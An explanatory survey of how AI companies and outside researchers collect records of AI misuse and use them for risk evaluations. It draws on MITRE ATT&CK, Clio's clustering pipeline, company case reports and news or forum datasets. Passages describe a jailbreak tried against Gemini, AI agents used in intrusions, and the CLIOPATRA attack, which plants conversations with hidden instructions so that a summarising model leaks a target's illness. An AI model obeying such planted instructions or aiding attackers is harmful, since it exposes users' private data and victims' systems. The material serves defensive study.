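# Collecting real-world attempts to misuse AI and building risk evaluations from them

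## What a misuse corpus is and why evaluators want one

A misuse corpus is a collection of records of real-world attempts to use AI systems for harm, such as hacking, fraud and propaganda, labelled for analysis. AI companies build these collections from activity on their own services, while security firms and academics use news reports, criminal forums and other sources available outside those companies. Some evaluators draw on the records to design risk evaluations, which are tests and studies meant to show how much an AI system could contribute to a given harm. Most of the published work deals with cyberattacks, partly because security researchers already had detailed catalogues of attackers' methods before language models were widely used.

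A single record in a misuse corpus can be very small. One line in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) covers a request made before 2025, when a hacking group backed by the Russian government gave Gemini, Google's AI assistant, a piece of code and asked for AES encryption, a standard way of scrambling data with a secret key. Programmers ask for the same thing every day, and nothing in the wording marks it as part of an attack. Google's analysts identified the request by who sent it. They were already tracking government-backed hackers and their infrastructure through technical signals. They matched those signals to activity on Google's own services and then read the prompts, partly with the help of a language model.

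The analysts filed the request under "payload crafting", the payload being the part of an attack that does the damage. The same request almost certainly appears in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that draws on the same records. It is worded there as "add malware encryption functionality to existing code" and listed under the attack stage called weaponization. The original entry doesn't contain the word "malware", so somebody made a judgement about what the code was for.

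The last step is to test the model. If attackers want help hiding malicious code, an evaluator can check how well the model hides things. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 hacking challenges, some of which require the model to operate on a machine without setting off its detection software. The misuse records helped the team decide which skills to test, but the challenges themselves came from a vendor's private library.

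### Attempts, successes and attacks on AI itself

The Russian group is a threat actor, meaning a person or group that attempts an attack, fraud or other deliberate harm. Its request is a misuse attempt, which is an effort to get an AI system's help with such harm, whether or not the system helps or anything comes of it. Most entries in a misuse corpus are attempts, and they fall short of a successful attack in different ways.

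Sometimes the model refuses. One government-backed group gave Gemini a publicly available jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass a model's safety training, and asked for code that would flood a website with traffic. Gemini declined, and the group abandoned the session. In other cases the model helps, but nobody knows what happened next. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied accounts that Anthropic had banned and deliberately gave weight to working malware even when they had no evidence that anyone had used it. They write that their danger scores "are not predictions of whether an attack will be successful".

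An attacker can also use the output and gain little. DRAGONBRIDGE, a pro-China propaganda network, began putting AI-generated news presenters into YouTube videos as early as 2022, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found no significant rise in engagement from real viewers. Google has since reported an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, which it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit in a wide-scale attack, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit beforehand. A corpus could reasonably count both cases as misuse, but neither is good evidence of damage.

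An attempt can also succeed only in part. The intruders who stole large amounts of data from the Mexican government in early 2026 also tried to move from office networks into the systems that run physical equipment. According to OODA Loop's *AI-Driven Cyberattack on Mexico Couldn't Breach OT Systems* (2026), they failed to do so, even with AI.

Using AI for an attack is also different from attacking an AI system. A fraudster who has a chatbot write a phishing email is using AI for an attack, while someone who hides instructions in a document so that a company's AI assistant hands over customer files is attacking the AI system. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, described in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Jailbreaks involve both, since the attacker defeats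 a model's safeguards in order to use the model.

In its January 2025 data, Google Threat Intelligence Group overwhelmingly saw AI used to speed up ordinary campaigns. A year later, Google (2026) still had not seen government-backed hackers attack leading models directly, but it had seen private companies frequently try to extract, or in effect copy, its models.

### What counts as one case

Corpora differ in their unit of record, which is what one entry stands for. It may be a prompt, a conversation, an account, an actor, a campaign or an incident reported in the news. The choice of unit can change the measured size of a problem by three orders of magnitude.

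The number of entries in a misuse corpus depends on what counts as one entry, as a breach in Mexico shows. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker broke into nine government agencies with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Investigators at the firm Gambit Security recovered the logs, and Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that they counted 1,088 prompts, which produced 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. MITRE's catalogue of attacks lists all of this as one campaign. A corpus of victims would have nine entries for it, and a corpus of accounts would have ten if the attacker had used ten accounts. Sources also disagree about how many people were involved, with Hackread describing a lone hacker and OODA Loop a small group.

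The unit of counting can change a ranking as well as a total. In Google's January 2025 data, more than 20 hacking groups backed by China used Gemini, compared with more than 10 backed by Iran. But the Iranian groups used it most heavily, so Iran ranks first when usage is counted instead of groups. One group, APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian usage.

For the same reason, a large number in a headline may not be the number of attackers. The 13,873 observations that Guru and colleagues analysed came from 832 accounts, or about 17 per account. An attacker who opens a new account after each ban also adds entries to a corpus of accounts, even though the number of attackers stays the same. A claim that misuse has doubled therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it counts observations, accounts or attackers.

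### The attack chain and MITRE ATT&CK

To compare records, analysts need a shared vocabulary for what the attacker was trying to do. Cybersecurity has two that nearly everyone uses.

The older idea is the attack chain, or kill chain, which divides a cyberattack into ordered stages, from the first look at a target to the attacker's final objective. It goes back to *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin. They were worried about well-resourced groups that run campaigns for years, and thought the usual defences focused too much on software flaws and on cleaning up after a successful break-in. If an attack has to pass through a series of stages, defenders can try to stop it at any of them.

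The table lists the seven stages given in textbooks such as Runestone Academy's *Cyber Killchain*, each with a request that government-backed hackers made to Gemini at that stage.

| Stage | What the attacker does | A recorded request to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | Explain a public database of US intelligence personnel |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious file or program | Add encryption to existing code |
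| Delivery | Gets it to the victim, for example by email | Write content aimed at a US defence organisation |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to make the code run | Research flaws in WinRM, a Windows tool for remote management |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | Sign an Outlook plug-in and deploy it silently to all computers |
| Command and control | Steers the compromised machine from a distance | Write code to read Windows event logs remotely |
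| Actions on objectives | Does what the attack was for | Automate logins to a compromised account |

The scheme works well for computer break-ins but less well for other harms. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues list "brainstorm ideas for a PR campaign" under weaponization, next to malware encryption, presumably because no other category fit better.

The second vocabulary is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE began in 2013 and compiles mainly from published threat intelligence and incident reports. Its main categories are tactics and techniques, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as the "why" and the "how" of an action. For example, Credential Access is the tactic of getting hold of passwords and account names. Dumping credentials, which means copying them out of a computer's memory or storage, is a technique that serves it. Sub-techniques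 are more specific, such as dumping credentials from one particular protected area of Windows. Procedures are the most specific level and describe what a given attacker did and with which tool.

Unlike the stages of the attack chain, the tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not involve all of them. An attacker may steal passwords, explore the network, and then steal more passwords. In April 2026, MITRE increased the number of tactics from 14 to 15 by splitting Defense Evasion into Stealth, for hiding, and Defense Impairment, for breaking the tools that defenders rely on. The October 2026 version, set out in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. Studies that used an earlier version still show the old 14 tactics. Guru and colleagues published theirs in June 2026 but had mapped their accounts to version 18, which predates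 the split.

The best label for the Russian group's request is probably Encrypted/Encoded File, a sub-technique in which the attacker scrambles a file so that security software will not recognise it. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024) lists it under the tactic Stealth. But attackers also use AES to conceal the traffic between malware and the people who control it, which is a different sub-technique that appears in MITRE's *Encrypted Channel* (2020). One line about "provided code" is not enough to tell which sub-technique applies. A label also does not always capture the attacker's motive. MITRE gives the Mexican breach as an example of Encrypted/Encoded File, but the operator there had Claude Code encode a payload to get round a restriction on characters.

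A corpus that records whole campaigns avoids some of this guesswork, because one entry can have many labels. For example, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* is a single entry for an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Its notes on individual techniques describe how the attacker used the model.

### What tests measure and what they leave out

Evaluators could test models for hacking ability well before anyone had a large misuse corpus. The cheapest test is a set of questions, often multiple choice, that a program or another model marks. Such tests scale well, but it is hard to write questions that a model cannot answer from memory, and a model that knows what credential dumping is may not be able to do it.

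Capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs, require a model to carry out a task. The evaluator gives the model a goal, a description of the environment and a tool such as a command line, and the model has to find a hidden string of text, the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. Rodriguez and colleagues describe CTFs as the most common way to test language models' offensive skills. They also point out that a challenge typically has a single target and artificial limits, while a real company network is large and messy. Simulated networks, also called cyber ranges, partly fix this. There, the model must plan and combine several skills, such as exploring a network, writing code and manipulating the services it finds.

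Another method is to study human users. People attempt a task with and without the model, and the evaluator compares the results. The difference directly measures uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI, or how much less it costs them. Rodriguez and colleagues separate capability uplift, where AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where it lets attackers work faster or at larger scale. A skilled group might gain considerable throughput uplift but no capability uplift. Evaluators can also try to forecast how a model will affect the cost and frequency of attacks.

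Nobody can tell from a test score alone which real attacks would become cheaper or more common. In an example from Rodriguez and colleagues, a defender cannot tell from a high score on a reverse engineering CTF whether to buy protection against reverse engineering or rewrite the incident response plan.

Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of work, including 5 to hide the malware and 60 to find a way into the network. A model that hides malware perfectly saves the attacker at most 5 hours, while a mediocre model that halves the time needed to find a way in saves 30. If each model is tested only on the task it helps with, the first scores far higher even though it helps the attacker far less. The 60-hour stage is a bottleneck, meaning a stage that takes a large share of the attacker's time, money or skill. Evaluators can't tell from either score which stage is the bottleneck, how often people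 attempt this kind of attack, or whether those people use AI to help.

A misuse corpus supplies some of the missing information, especially what attackers ask for and how often. The hours an attack takes have to come from investigations of past breaches and from experts' estimates. Google DeepMind's framework therefore combines all three sources to find where AI could make attacks "faster, cheaper, or easier" (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*).

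Misuse records need careful reading even as evidence of what attackers want. Google Threat Intelligence Group found only three Russian government-backed groups on Gemini, and most of what they did there looked benign. Google's analysts suggested that the groups might be avoiding a Western service that could monitor them, running models on their own machines, or using a competitor's service, so these findings don't show that Russian hackers have little interest in AI.

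Records also age quickly. In January 2025 the same analysts saw attackers becoming more productive with AI but no sign of novel capabilities. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) had reported malware in live operations that used AI to change its own behaviour while running. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered use on an industrial scale. An evaluator who built tests only from the January records would have had no reason to include self-altering malware.

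## How AI companies gather misuse records from their own services

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, but the conversations are far too numerous for staff to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) puts the traffic at millions of messages a day. Companies therefore filter the conversations in stages until analysts can study the remaining cases one by one. Each stage removes some real misuse along with the harmless conversations.

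### From a flag to a written case

Many cases begin with a classifier, a program that scores conversations for signs of a banned use. Google runs classifiers on Gemini, and Anthropic used automated safeguards and staff investigations to find the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. Staff don't review a conversation that scores below the classifier's threshold unless they have another reason to, so many cases can be missed. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in one group of requests for a novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of "unconstrained" role-play conversations. The classifiers also wrongly flagged CVs, combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and programming questions about security and networking. The programming questions are the biggest problem for a collection of cyber misuse records,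 since students and defenders ask much the same things as attackers. These figures date from 2024, and Anthropic has since updated its classifiers.

Other cases start with a tip or a clue from outside the service, such as an internet address that investigators have tied to an attacker. Google has an advantage here because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group based its May 2026 report on Mandiant's investigations, Gemini activity and its own research. Outside leads can reveal misuse of another company's model, which no classifier on Gemini could catch. But they mostly lead to attackers whom somebody has already noticed. If no security firm tracks a group and its victims haven't discovered the break-in, the group can enter the corpus only through a classifier.

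An analyst then reads the flagged conversations and decides what the user was trying to do. Anthropic has a dedicated team that investigates sophisticated cases in depth (Anthropic, 2025). Analysts presumably drop many cases where the intent stays unclear. Google would probably have dropped the Russian group's request to add encryption to some code if it hadn't already known who was asking.

The analyst also has to work out which accounts belong together. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a ChatGPT account, probably run from China, that generated a post about US intelligence agencies hacking mobile networks. Several X accounts that had been falsely claiming their ChatGPT data was stolen reposted it. Accounts linked to the ChatGPT user and accounts complaining of stolen data also quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours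 of each other. OpenAI concluded that they probably belonged to one network. None of the accounts complaining of stolen data appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so a search of ChatGPT prompts alone would have missed them.

Linking fails when attackers use other people's accounts. Software connects to a model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the paying customer, and criminals now steal these keys in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. Such activity at first looks to the provider like the customer's own.

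Once the analyst is confident, the company bans the accounts. This limits the harm but also ends the company's record of what the attacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. If OpenAI had banned the account when ChatGPT refused, it probably would not have learned this, and the refusal would have appeared to prevent the attack.

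Finally, someone writes up the case. Anthropic wrote one summary for each of the 832 banned accounts. Summaries protect users' privacy and make cases easier to compare, but they leave out most of the wording and the order of events. Anyone who later labels the summaries has only the details the writer chose to include.

### Why most flags are wrong

Misuse is rare, and this makes even a good classifier wrong most of the time. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A million conversations then give these results:

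| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags (0.94%) are correct. The classifier is accurate on both harmful and harmless conversations, but there are so many harmless ones that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the harmful ones it catches.

Catching more of the malicious conversations would barely help, because even a classifier that caught all 100 would be right in only 1% of its flags. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless conversations instead of 1%, there would be about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all flags would be right. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold for flagging, but the classifier then misses more of the real misuse.

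In this example, the classifiers flag about a hundred innocent conversations for each malicious one, so people have to review the flags before the company bans anyone. If each flag takes five minutes, one reviewer would need about 841 hours, or 21 working weeks, to check all 10,094, and a large service would produce that many again within days. Confirmed cases take much longer, because analysts have to link the accounts and trace what happened outside the service. The size of the corpus therefore depends heavily on how many analysts the company employs. A team that can investigate 50 operations in a quarter will write up about 50, whether the classifiers found signs of 60 or 600.

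Counting flags by account instead of by conversation leaves fewer false alarms to review. If an ordinary user has 20 conversations, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three or more flags is about 1 in 1,000. An attacker with 20 malicious conversations would almost certainly get that many. In practice the errors aren't independent. A security engineer whose questions set off the classifier once will probably set it off every week, so the remaining false alarms fall mostly on people who do security work. An attacker who spreads requests over many accounts may also never reach three flags on any of them.

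### How Clio finds coordinated abuse

Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, partly to catch abuse that can't be seen in any single conversation. Clio uses language models to group conversations and describe each group, so analysts can look for suspicious patterns without reading the conversations.

Clio works in four main steps. First, a small model extracts a short description from each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Second, another program turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means uses these numbers to divide the conversations into a chosen number of clusters. Third, a larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each cluster and writes a title and summary. Fourth, another model checks the summaries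 and removes any cluster that still contains private information. Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and arranges the rest into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier than artificial ones written to fit a category, so Clio may well be less accurate on them. A run on 100,000 conversations cost only about $49.

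Clio found a large cluster of conversations from many accounts that all asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff looked into the accounts, found that somebody was running them together to produce spam, and removed them. Clio also led staff to many accounts that used an identical complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play, and to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their wording enough to get past a simple text search, but Clio still grouped their conversations because it compares meanings.

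Anthropic has also used Clio when it didn't know what to look for. After launching Claude's ability to operate a computer in October 2024, it ran Clio on conversations that used the ability. It also ran Clio on conversations about US politics before that year's election. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.

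Clio can also check the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they differed revealed the errors with CVs and role-play. The comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it would miss any mistake the model and the classifiers share.

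For safety work, Anthropic switches off two of Clio's privacy protections, the minimum cluster size and the final check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Staff review each case before banning anyone. The analysis excludes some customers' conversations, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts rule out keeping data. Even with the two protections off, Clio finds patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse.

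### Attacks on Clio's privacy protections

Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on whether Clio's summaries are reliably anonymous. If they were, a company could share them with outside researchers, giving evaluators a much broader view of misuse than selected cases can.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and tried to extract a person's illness from its published summaries. They mixed artificial medical conversations into a sample of 1,000 real chats from a public dataset. They assumed the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom.

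The attack exploits Clio's minimum cluster size. If Clio discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker submits 49 fake conversations that closely match the target's known details. Clio discards these by themselves, but if the target's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a summary. The fake conversations also contain hidden instructions for the summary-writing model to include the target's disease.

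The attack's success depended on which models ran inside the copy. With Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, an attacker who guessed only when a summary gave an answer named a disease in 65% of cases, and 98% of those guesses were right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the same attacker named a disease in only 17% of cases but was always right. When the attacker had to guess every time and used a language model to interpret the summaries, the success rate with Claude models was 39%, compared with 22% for guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone.

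When Annamalai and colleagues ran the final privacy check on 163 cluster summaries from which they had extracted a disease, it flagged none. More than half got the best possible privacy rating, apparently because they contained no names or addresses. A variation of the attack, aimed at coding conversations, recovered secret API keys in 56% of cases.

The attack is harder on a real run of Clio, which covers far more than 1,000 conversations. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 2% among 100,000. Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was, but acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it announced a pilot that let outside researchers study Claude usage through Clio, and an outside audit in which testers failed to identify any user. Annamalai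 and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an outsider who plants conversations, and that opening Clio to researchers gives people more reason to try the attack. They seem right about the gap in the audit. It is still unclear whether anyone could carry out the attack on the live service, since they never tried it there.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) studied a simpler failure, in which a summary quotes a user directly. Mehta planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 artificial conversations, then grouped them into clusters and summarised them. When the summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings leaked at least one. Publishing only clusters of at least 25 conversations and deleting anything that looked like personal data eliminated the leaks. This is limited evidence that these safeguards work, because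 the deletion step searched for the same kinds of strings that Mehta had planted. The test also doesn't apply directly to Clio, whose models are supposed to paraphrase.

Mehta's fix reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. This matters for misuse research because misuse is rare, so an analyst would often expect to find it in small clusters. Annamalai and colleagues also tested a system with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one conversation can affect the output. This made the attacker's answers much less reliable, but earlier work had found that such a system also produces less useful summaries. For now, a company that wants to share misuse patterns safely has to describe many of the rare ones less precisely or leave them out.

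### What the companies publish

Outsiders mostly get case reports instead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published at least one in 2026. The reports differ in what they cover and in how the companies judge AI's contribution.

| Report (2026) | Coverage | What a case contains | Clues to the actor | How the company judges AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | Two scams, one operation aimed at US officials and analysts, four influence operations | Actor, behaviour, use of the model, impact | Language, working hours, VPN use, users' own statements | Online engagement and the scammers' own figures |
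| OpenAI, June | Two influence campaigns | Actor, behaviour, activity on other platforms, impact | Language, VPN use, uploaded work reports, links between X accounts | Spread beyond the original platform |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, September | Gemini and other companies' tools, since May 2026 | Course of the intrusion and the AI tools involved | Evidence from the victim's systems, apparent motive | Speed and degree of automation |
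| Google Threat Intelligence Group, November | Gemini and other companies' tools | The attackers' AI system and the traces it left | Language | Speed and automation, at the cost of stealth |
| Anthropic, September | Seven areas of harm, December 2025 to August 2026 | Actor, targets, workflow, technical traces for defenders | Language, aliases, targets, public reporting | Speed, scale and depth |

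OpenAI's reports are the most useful source on fraud and propaganda. In one February case, a fake dating service, probably run from Cambodia, targeted men in Indonesia. Its social media advertisements sent them to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the victims for larger and larger payments. They also used it for office work, including daily reports that estimated how much money they could take from each victim.

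Google's cases tend to be break-ins. In the main September case, an attacker got into an organisation's cloud systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions into a system that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing its own errors as it ran. SecurityBrief reported another intrusion, in which an attacker used a victim's cloud account to switch on AI services and run AI workloads at the victim's expense. In November, Google described what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers using a system named exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) notes that such tools leave noisy traces, so investigators probably find them more easily than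 careful human intruders.

Anthropic's report covers the widest range of misuse, from cyberattacks and surveillance to biological misuse and illicit distillation (training a model on another model's outputs without permission). Its cyber cases are very detailed. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents test whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. Another group downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

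#### Who was behind it

Companies rarely know for certain who is behind an account, so they infer it from small clues. OpenAI traced one set of accounts to mainland China, although the users were writing emails for a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. They prompted in Simplified Chinese, which is standard on the mainland, while Hong Kong typically uses Traditional characters. They were also mostly active during mainland business hours. Some of the Cambodian scammers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

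In June, OpenAI judged that the users in one cluster probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, partly because they had uploaded a report about their own strategy. It could not establish which institution the users in the other cluster belonged to. OpenAI was not a neutral observer of the other cluster's campaign, because it was one of the targets, but it was open about weak points in the evidence. For example, it noted that shared images were not enough to tie the campaign to an earlier Chinese operation.

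Anthropic gives each actor a label, such as GTG-10007, and adds outside evidence where it can. It traced GTG-10007 to Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. The group targeted about fifty organisations and used AI agents to look for unknown flaws in security products, including while the operators were away. Anthropic says that investigators can no longer take a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded state group, because a student or a lone hacktivist with AI can now run an operation that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

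#### How much AI helped

That comparison with a year earlier is a claim about uplift, the hardest part of a case report to check. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The records show what happened with AI. In one breach, for example, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. But nobody observed the same criminals attempting the job without AI, so analysts have to estimate how that would have gone. Their estimate may be good, since they know how long such work used to take, but a reader can't verify it from the case.

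Google's six-hour figure has the same problem. John Hultquist, the company's chief threat analyst, went further in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, saying that all threat actors probably use AI by now and have benefited from it. That is an expert's judgement about attackers in general, which no set of cases could establish.

OpenAI mostly judges impact instead, and is more sceptical. It rated its June campaigns in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads, because most posts got little or no engagement. In February it found that some AI-generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. It concluded that the popularity of the accounts posting them mattered more than the use of AI. For the dating scam, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed. Their messages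 suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not confirm either figure, and scammers who report to a boss have reasons to exaggerate.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports differ partly because they cover different kinds of misuse. AI can do much of a computer break-in by itself, but a propaganda post still needs an audience. An evaluator who read only OpenAI's reports might conclude that AI adds little to misuse, while one who read only Anthropic's might conclude that AI changes misuse completely.

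Anthropic warns that the cases in its reports "aren't typical misuse" and says it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. The reports therefore show what some attackers have managed to do, but not how common such misuse is. Larger collections, such as the 12,000 instances behind Google DeepMind's framework, are better suited to estimating that, though selection affects them too.

Anthropic also states that, apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse in its report involved Fable or Mythos, its strongest classes of model. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic points to safeguards that greatly limit what Fable and Mythos will do in harmful cyber tasks. These may well explain the result, but some misuse of the stronger models may also have escaped detection. Either way, the cases are evidence about what attackers did with weaker models, and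 an evaluator can't infer from them what the strongest ones would add. Some attackers clearly want access to stronger models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

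## How outsiders gather misuse records: news, criminal forums, decoy servers and chat logs

Researchers outside the AI companies can't read what attackers type into ChatGPT or Gemini, so they rely on news reports, posts on criminal forums, traffic to decoy servers, and conversations that users agreed to publish. These sources can reveal misuse of any company's models, including open-weight models, which people download and run on their own machines, where no provider monitors them. But except in the chat logs, researchers rarely see the attackers' requests.

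### News reports and incident databases

Anyone can submit a news report about harm involving an AI system to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether it qualifies and file it with other reports of the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects and sorts news articles automatically. It also lists hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm but didn't. Editors catch mistakes that software would make, but they can handle only a limited number of reports. The database may therefore grow because more people submit reports, and the OECD monitor because newspapers write more about AI.

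*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline closer to the OECD's approach. It started with about 683 million records, nearly all news articles in English or Chinese. Software first kept the articles whose main keywords matched a list of more than 100 AI terms. A language model then checked whether each remaining article described a risk from AI and, if so, extracted details such as the people involved, the AI system, the date and the place. An article counted as a report of a specific event only if it named a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and either a time or a place. This requirement removed opinion pieces and policy debates.

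Next, the software merged reports of the same event. For each report, it retrieved the 150 most similar by full text and the 150 most similar by extracted details, and a classifier estimated which of these described the same event. A report could join a group only if it matched every report already there. Zhang and colleagues had first tried grouping two reports whenever both matched a third, but this put more than 260,000 reports into one group. Finally, another language model labelled each incident by risk level, subject and cause.

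| Step | What was left | How well the step did in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Match AI keywords | 5.35 million articles | Found 95.6% of 9,561 reports from existing incident databases |
| Identify AI risks | 777,100 reports | 95.5% of the articles it kept were correct, and it found 97.2% of those it should have |
| Keep specific events | 264,776 reports | 90.2% of the reports it kept were correct, but it found only 76.2% of those it should have |
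| Merge reports of one event | 54,386 incidents | Produced 476 groups where there were really 351 incidents |
| Label each incident | 54,386 incidents | Right about intent in 78% of cases and about risk level in 54% |

The pipeline is good at finding news about AI risks but much less reliable at identifying reports of specific events and grouping them by incident. It misses almost a quarter of these reports. It also splits some incidents into two or more groups, so the test produced 36% more groups than real incidents. If the same rate held across the whole collection, the true number of incidents would be about 40,000 rather than 54,386.

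The labels for cause and intent matter most to researchers looking for misuse, which is harm that a person caused on purpose. The model correctly identified whether a human or an AI system was the cause in 80% of cases, and whether the harm was intentional in 78%. If those errors were independent, it would get both right only 63% of the time. A researcher who selected every incident labelled as human and intentional would need to check the results by hand. Much of RiskNet isn't about misuse. The most common category, with 19.8% of incidents, covers AI systems that failed or were not capable enough. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm account for 18.2%, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation for 11.8%.

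The mix of sources also distorts the totals. About 177,000 of the 264,776 event reports, or two thirds, came from a single commercial feed of negative Chinese news about AI. That share reflects which feed the team bought more than where AI does harm, and Zhang and colleagues advise against reading the counts as a measure of all real-world harm.

#### How press interest shapes the record

Newspapers cover a few incidents heavily and most hardly at all. In RiskNet, 16,197 incidents have one report each, while the most heavily covered has 151. Merging reports of the same incident prevents that case from being counted 151 times, but it can't add cases that no journalist covered. A cloned voice that tricks a company into paying a large sum would probably make the news, at least if the company admitted it, but the Russian group's request to add encryption to some code would never have made the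 news by itself.

News databases are also less independent of the AI companies than they look. Reporters often learn about AI-enabled hacking from the companies' case reports or from the firms that investigate breaches, as they did with the intrusions in Mexico. When the same case appears in a provider's report and in an incident database, both records may come from a single source.

News is more useful for harms with visible victims, such as deepfake fraud and fake nude images, especially when the tools came from companies that publish nothing about misuse. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers sorted about 200 reported incidents by tactic, which didn't require knowing how common each tactic was. Measuring change over time is harder because an article may be a follow-up or a report on a court case, published long after the event.

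### Criminal forums

Forum posts show what people tell each other about using AI for crime, including complaints about failed attempts that newspapers would be unlikely to report. The largest study so far drew on CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from over 15 years of cybercrime discussion. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched the archive for AI-related words and kept the threads that began after October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. That left 97,895 threads up to December 2025.

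There were too many threads to read them all, so the team chose which to read in three ways. They picked 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 at random across topics that software had identified. They then had a small language model choose the other 2,603 by looking for discussions of "vibe coding", which means programming by describing what you want to an AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

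The threads the language model picked were longer and more detailed than the random ones, and about 80% of them were relevant. But on their own they would have been misleading, because the model found what the prompt asked for and missed uses of AI that were far more common on the forums. It was also almost always wrong about finer points, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. Anyone who builds a misuse corpus with a classifier faces the same problem, and only a random sample is likely to reveal it.

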